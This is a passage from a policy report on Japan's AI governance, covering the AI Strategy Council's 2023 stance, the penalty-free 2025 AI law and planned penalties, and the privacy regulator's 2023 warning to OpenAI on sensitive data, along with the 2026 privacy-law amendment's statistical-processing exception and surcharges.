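One of the government's advisers gave the clearest early warning about dependence on foreign AI. The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts chaired by Matsuo, first met on 11 May 2023. According to the council's minutes (AI戦略会議, 2023), one member said that foreign companies controlled AI and that the more Japan used it, the more the country's deficit would grow. The member put Japan's trade deficit in information services at 4.7 trillion yen and cited a forecast that cloud services alone would cost the country almost 10 trillion yen a year by 2030. The council does not publish speakers' names, but the speaker was probably Kunihiro Tanaka, president of the Japanese cloud company Sakura Internet, which would benefit from more spending on domestic computing.

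Another member doubted that Japan could write good safety rules if it could only observe foreign models from outside. This member recommended building at least one model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, so that Japanese researchers could study how such systems worked. Both advisers objected to Japan using AI without also learning to build it, but neither wanted it to stop using ChatGPT, and the second thought foreign models would be good enough in the short term.

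### The AI Strategy Council's reply

On 26 May, the council set out the case for going ahead, in *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023). It argued that Japan was well suited to generative AI, and the official summary lists five reasons: strong research, a favourable view of robots and AI, a rapidly shrinking workforce, a great need to digitalise, and Japanese attention to detail and creativity. The council called the image of humans living alongside robots such as Doraemon and Astro Boy an "intangible asset".

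The labour shortage is the strongest of these reasons, because an office that cannot recruit staff benefits from software that does some of the work. But the shortage does little for an illustrator whose client has just switched to AI. The robot characters are even weaker evidence that people would accept ChatGPT. Both characters came from manga, and manga artists were among those who objected to training AI on unlicensed work.

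The council did not dismiss the critics, but argued that dealing with risks would encourage people to develop and use AI. It compared the necessary measures to guardrails. It said developers should first obey existing law and disclose more about their systems, and the government should consider new measures where existing rules fell short. It also asked the government to explain current copyright law and then study when AI training unfairly harmed copyright owners. It saw dependence on foreign AI as a reason for Japan to develop and use more AI, warning that without competitive developers the country could face a larger digital deficit and suddenly lose foreign AI services.

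Its seven categories of risk covered most of what the critics had raised:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- easier and more sophisticated crime
- disinformation that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- the use of AI in schools
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

Loss of control over AI was not among them, and none of the critics named above raised it either. Hirai and Yamamoto came closest, but they feared that people would choose to hand political decisions to AI. The council knew of the wider debate, since an annex on foreign developments mentions the pause letter of March 2023.

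### A law without penalties, and the plan to add them

Japan's AI law, which the Diet passed on 28 May 2025, largely followed the council's approach. It promotes AI research and use and provides for a national plan, guidelines and government investigations, but contains no penalties. Shigeru Ishiba, by then prime minister, told the council on 2 June that when AI violated people's rights, the state would investigate and, if necessary, guide or advise the company responsible.

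One council member called the lack of penalties a strength, according to the minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The member argued that regulators often hesitate to use laws with penalties when a case is unclear, and that without penalties, officials and companies could raise and investigate problems without fear. That is plausible for a company that wants to cooperate, but it does not help with one that refuses to. At the same meeting, another member, who wanted the entertainment industry to use more AI, said creators were still uneasy because the rules on their rights had not caught up.

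The government changed course within 18 months. On 27 November 2026 its AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the AI law and strengthen the state's powers, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, a duty Jiji thought was aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Shiozaki, from the party's 2023 AI project team and by then a state minister at the Cabinet Office, spoke at a meeting of the panel's working group that day.

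The planned penalties support the critics' view that guidance alone would not be enough, but the bill addresses cyberattacks, which few of them had emphasised. Cyberattacks were on the council's list in 2023, while artists and publishers were asking for control over training data and Hirai was defending human judgement in government. Jiji's account of the outline mentions neither demand. The government has yet to finalise the bill and submit it to the Diet.

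## The privacy regulator's warning to OpenAI

On 1 June 2023, fifty-two days after Altman met Kishida, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) warned OpenAI about its handling of personal data. The letter went to two American companies, OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The PPC announced the warning the next day in a news release. *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023) outlined the letter and advised businesses, public bodies and individuals who used generative AI.

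### What the PPC asked for

The PPC enforces the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), Japan's general privacy law. According to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), a business can usually collect personal information without consent if it specifies its purpose and tells people what that is. But Article 20 forbids a business to acquire sensitive personal information, such as medical history, criminal record, race or creed, without the person's prior consent. The listed exceptions include protecting someone's life when consent is hard to obtain.

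The PPC's first demand applied that article to ChatGPT. OpenAI was not to acquire sensitive personal information without consent, whether about ChatGPT's users or about anyone else. When collecting training data, the company had to take four steps:

1. Try to keep sensitive personal information out of what it collects.
2. As soon as possible after collection, reduce any sensitive information the material may contain.
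3. If it still finds some, delete it or make the person unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before turning the material into a training dataset.
4. Stop collecting sensitive information from a particular site or third party if the person concerned or the PPC asks, unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

The first demand also covered prompts, the text that users type into ChatGPT. If a user had chosen not to let OpenAI train on a prompt, the company was not to handle sensitive information in it without a legitimate reason. Answering the user's question is presumably a legitimate reason, since someone who asks about their own illness expects ChatGPT to process the question.

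The second demand was that OpenAI tell both users and non-users, in Japanese, what it used personal information for. Article 21 requires a business to notify people of this purpose or publish it.

### A web page about someone's illness

Suppose a woman's former neighbour names her in a blog post and says she has epilepsy. OpenAI's crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, reaches the post. Article 20 already allowed a company to collect such information if the woman herself or a news organisation had published it, but a neighbour's blog does not qualify.

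For the first step, OpenAI might set its crawler to skip sites where people often discuss named patients, but the crawler would probably still collect an ordinary personal blog. For the second, the company could run a filter that looks for names near medical terms. The PPC left the choice of method to OpenAI. If someone at the company noticed the post after filtering, the third step would require OpenAI to delete it or remove whatever identified the woman. Under the fourth, she could ask the company to stop collecting such information from the blog.

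The third step covers only what OpenAI finds. A post that the filter misses enters the training data, and none of the four steps calls for changing a model that OpenAI has already trained. Privacy experts interviewed in *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny* (Sakamaki, 2023) doubted that OpenAI could find and delete one person's sensitive information after training. The fourth step also depends on the woman learning about the post and guessing that OpenAI might copy it.

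Article 20 forbids acquiring the information, yet OpenAI already has a copy by the second step. Yoichiro Itakura, a privacy lawyer, told Sakamaki that the PPC had distinguished collecting data from acquiring it, and had allowed OpenAI to collect it. He said this "seems lenient" compared with the PPC's existing rules. But the distinction made the law workable for a company that copies web pages in bulk, because a strict reading could have put OpenAI in breach as soon as its crawler copied the neighbour's post.

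### Advice to ChatGPT's users

The PPC also warned OpenAI's customers that they could break the law themselves. A business that enters personal data into a chatbot without consent may violate the APPI if the provider uses the data for anything except producing the answer. The PPC told businesses to check that the provider would not train on the data. It gave public bodies the same advice and said they had to limit the personal information in their prompts to what their purpose required. Yokosuka had already taken such precautions in its April trial.

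The PPC told individuals that a chatbot might later repeat, accurately or inaccurately, personal information they had typed. It warned that answers could contain false information about people, and advised users to read the provider's terms and privacy policy before deciding what to enter.

### Guidance, not an order

The PPC issued the warning under Article 147 of the APPI, which lets it give guidance and advice. Atsumi & Sakai's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023) describes it as the first such guidance to a generative AI platform company. The PPC did not find that OpenAI had broken the law, and it imposed no fine. Its outline of the warning set no deadline.

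Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*, an entry in an online tracker of regulation, is headed "Adopted PPC order", but the text below the heading describes a warning. An order would have been much more serious. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, under the law then in force the PPC normally investigated and gave guidance, then made a formal recommendation, and could usually issue an order only if the company ignored the recommendation and harm was imminent. The PPC could not fine companies directly, and criminal penalties applied only if a company disobeyed an order.

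The English word "warning" may sound harsher than the Japanese term, *chūi kanki*, which means calling attention to something. The PPC used the same term for its advice to the public.

Italy's regulator had suspended ChatGPT in March, whereas the PPC left the service running in Japan but reserved the right to act again if it identified new concerns. Sakamaki called the guidance "only a slap on the hand", but counted the PPC as the second regulator in the world to take action against OpenAI. South Korea's regulator had contacted the company in April to check for violations, according to the Cabinet Office.

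Neither Sakamaki's article of 9 June nor the Deccan Herald report of 2 June includes a response from OpenAI. Altman returned to Tokyo ten days after the announcement, but the Inquirer's headline on that visit was about global coordination on AI. The PPC's published demands did not call for a public reply, so outsiders had little way of knowing whether OpenAI carried out the four steps.

### The G7 meeting and the experts' doubts

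The PPC's chairperson was due to host the G7's privacy regulators in late June. The experts Sakamaki interviewed disagreed about the warning's merits but agreed that the PPC probably wanted to show, before that meeting, that Japan was not ignoring personal data in AI. Itakura thought the PPC might have come under pressure to act. These are inferences from the timing, whereas the PPC's stated reason was that generative AI had become widespread in Japan. But the PPC opened its public advice by citing the communiqué that G7 leaders had issued in Hiroshima on 20 May, so it was at least presenting its action as part of the G7's work.

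In a joint statement, which the PPC published in Japanese, the regulators said that existing privacy law applied to generative AI. They noted that Italy had lifted its suspension after improvements to transparency and people's rights. They also listed concerns that the PPC had not raised in its published demands to OpenAI. They wanted people to be able to see, correct and delete information about themselves, and safeguards against attackers who extract personal data from a trained model. They asked developers to consider privacy from the design stage and document their choices.

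Daisuke Tatsuno, a partner at Baker McKenzie in Tokyo, was surprised that the PPC had acted while the European Union was still debating its AI law. He saw the warning as a sign that Japan was determined to regulate generative AI more strictly. Others thought the warning was too narrow. Ryoji Mori, a privacy lawyer, asked why the PPC had limited itself to machine learning and ignored what users type in and what ChatGPT produces. The PPC had largely left out ChatGPT's output, but its warning did cover prompts from users who had opted out of having them used for training, and its public advice covered other prompts.

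Hiroshi Miyashita, a law professor at Chuo University, questioned the focus on sensitive information. He said search engines and sites that collect social media posts also gather it, so strict enforcement could reach far beyond AI while missing what was new about AI. Italy's regulator, by contrast, had objected to the use of personal data in general to improve algorithms, he said. Itakura agreed that the problem predated ChatGPT, noting that the PPC had never settled when someone could lawfully search for a politician's illness without the politician's consent. Itakura's clients mostly needed advice on sending personal data to OpenAI overseas, which Altman's reported offer to keep sensitive data in Japan might have made easier.

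### The statistical-processing exception

The PPC began reviewing the APPI in November 2023 and later proposed relaxing the rule it had cited to OpenAI. In a February 2025 paper, it argued that statistics with no link to particular individuals pose little risk to anyone's rights, and it counted some AI development as producing statistics. The PPC kept the proposal in its January 2026 reform policy, and the Diet passed the amendment on 10 July 2026.

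Katsuya Uga, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, said in the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) that the exception is needed because developers who crawl the web struggle to exclude sensitive information and cannot realistically ask everyone for consent. As a result, he said, the most conscientious companies hold back. Legal 500's *Japan* describes the exception as a response to legal doubt about collecting public web pages for training.

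Masayuki Watanabe, a lawyer at the Miyake law firm, sets out the conditions in *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22* (2026):

- The information is public when the developer collects it.
- The developer uses it only for statistical processing, or to supply it to someone else for that purpose.
- The developer publishes its name and a description of the processing beforehand, and keeps this notice available and up to date for as long as it handles the information.
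- It stays within the published purpose, keeps the information secure and generally does not pass it on.

Statistical processing means analysing a large body of information to find its trends or characteristics. The result must not be information about individuals, and the PPC must recognise the activity in its rules as unlikely to harm people's rights. The government told the Diet that AI development can qualify, but Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, calls the concept "not a free pass". Watanabe thinks statistical processing could include a language model's initial training on bulk text, but not a system that scores individual job applicants.

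The exception is not yet in force. The government must bring it and the rest of the amendment's main provisions into effect by mid-July 2028. Some criminal penalties start earlier, on 17 January 2027.

### The same page under the new rule

Once the exception applies, OpenAI could collect the neighbour's post without the woman's consent if it had published its notice and used the post only for qualifying training. It could not rely on the exception if the blog was private when it obtained the post. It also could not use the post to estimate her health risks for an insurer, because that would produce information about her.

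The case is harder if a stranger learns from the finished model that she has epilepsy. Expert witnesses told the Diet that training a foundation model does not anonymise the data. They warned that someone might recover personal information from the model, or work out whether a particular person's record had been in the training data. The government replied that the risk was very low, because statistical processing must generalise information even further than the anonymisation rules require. It also promised rules to prevent people from restoring the original data.

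The witnesses had the better argument. They were describing what a trained model may retain, whereas the government's position was about what a developer should produce. The government itself accepted that no general technique can prove a model has completely erased personal information. It also said that a developer who took reasonable precautions would not automatically break the rules if some link to an individual remained.

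The woman might learn of the collection from OpenAI's notice. On 1 October 2026 the PPC's secretariat presented draft rules for these notices, which are summarised in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026). A developer would have to post the details on a public web page that search engines can read. If two companies shared data under the exception, the page would have to name both. The draft gives no start date, and each proposal is still a question for the PPC's commissioners. The woman could learn from such a notice that OpenAI collects public blogs, but probably not that it had copied the post about her.

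### How much of the warning survives

The exception removes the legal basis for part of the 2023 warning, including much of what the PPC asked for on training data.

| The PPC's demand in 2023 | Position once the exception is in force |
|---|---|
| Keep sensitive information out of collection and reduce what gets in | No longer necessary under Article 20 for public information that meets the conditions |
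| Delete or de-identify what remains before building the dataset | Not a general requirement of the statute, though the PPC's rules may require similar precautions |
| Honour requests not to collect from a site | Weaker for public sites, because the exception does not depend on the person's agreement |
| Leave sensitive information in opted-out prompts alone | Still applies, because a private prompt is not public information |
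| State in Japanese what personal information is used for | Still applies, with an additional public notice for anyone using the exception |

In *個人情報保護法ニュース No.19* (2026), Watanabe sees more continuity between the warning and the amendment, because the government told the Diet it intended to encourage developers to delete or disguise sensitive information before training. He may prove right in practice, but in 2023 the PPC wanted information about the woman's illness removed because OpenAI lacked her consent, and under the exception OpenAI will not need it. How much protection she keeps will depend largely on rules that the PPC has not finished.

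### Medical records and the objections in the Diet

A second exception in the amendment lets one organisation give another personal data for statistical processing without consent, even if the data is not public. The government confirmed in the Diet that a company could receive unpublished medical histories with patients' names attached. Both organisations would have to publish details and sign an agreement, and the provider would break the law if it left in names that were clearly unnecessary and easy to remove.

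Opposition members wanted hospitals to remove names first in every case. The government refused, arguing that this would burden hospitals because much of their data is not in structured records. On 8 July an upper house committee rejected an amendment that would have excluded sensitive information from the exceptions. But the committee asked the PPC to supervise such uses closely, including those by foreign companies, and to consider the risk that AI models might identify people or infer sensitive facts about them.

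Scholars remained divided. Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University warned in a September 2026 Toyo Keizai article that using data without consent would raise the risk of privacy violations and crime. Uga accepted the case for the exception and worried more about enforcement.

### Surcharges

The amendment lets the PPC impose surcharges for the first time, equal to what a company gained from breaking the law. The 2025 AI law, by contrast, has no penalties. According to A&O Shearman, the PPC can order a surcharge only if the company failed to take reasonable care and the violation is of a listed type, brought the company money or other consideration, affected more than 1,000 people and caused significant harm.

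A developer that collected public medical information under the exception and then sold it could therefore face a surcharge. But the list does not cover merely acquiring sensitive information without consent, which was the subject of the 2023 warning. Members of the upper house criticised this omission. It could leave a developer that ignored the exception's conditions from the start less exposed to a surcharge than one that claimed the exception and later misused the data.

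Uga regretted that the surcharge only takes back a company's gains, while the European Union and China can set fines as a share of turnover. He also noted that the PPC has only about 240 staff, and that the government had dropped a plan to let consumer groups sue on people's behalf because businesses opposed it. He welcomed the lower threshold for orders, which the PPC had almost never issued. In about 20 years it had issued only one emergency order, which requires no prior recommendation.

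The government told the Diet that it could serve a payment order on a foreign company through a consulate, but would struggle to collect the money if the company had no assets in Japan. OpenAI has had an office in Tokyo since 2024, so an order may be easier to enforce against it now than when the PPC sent its warning.
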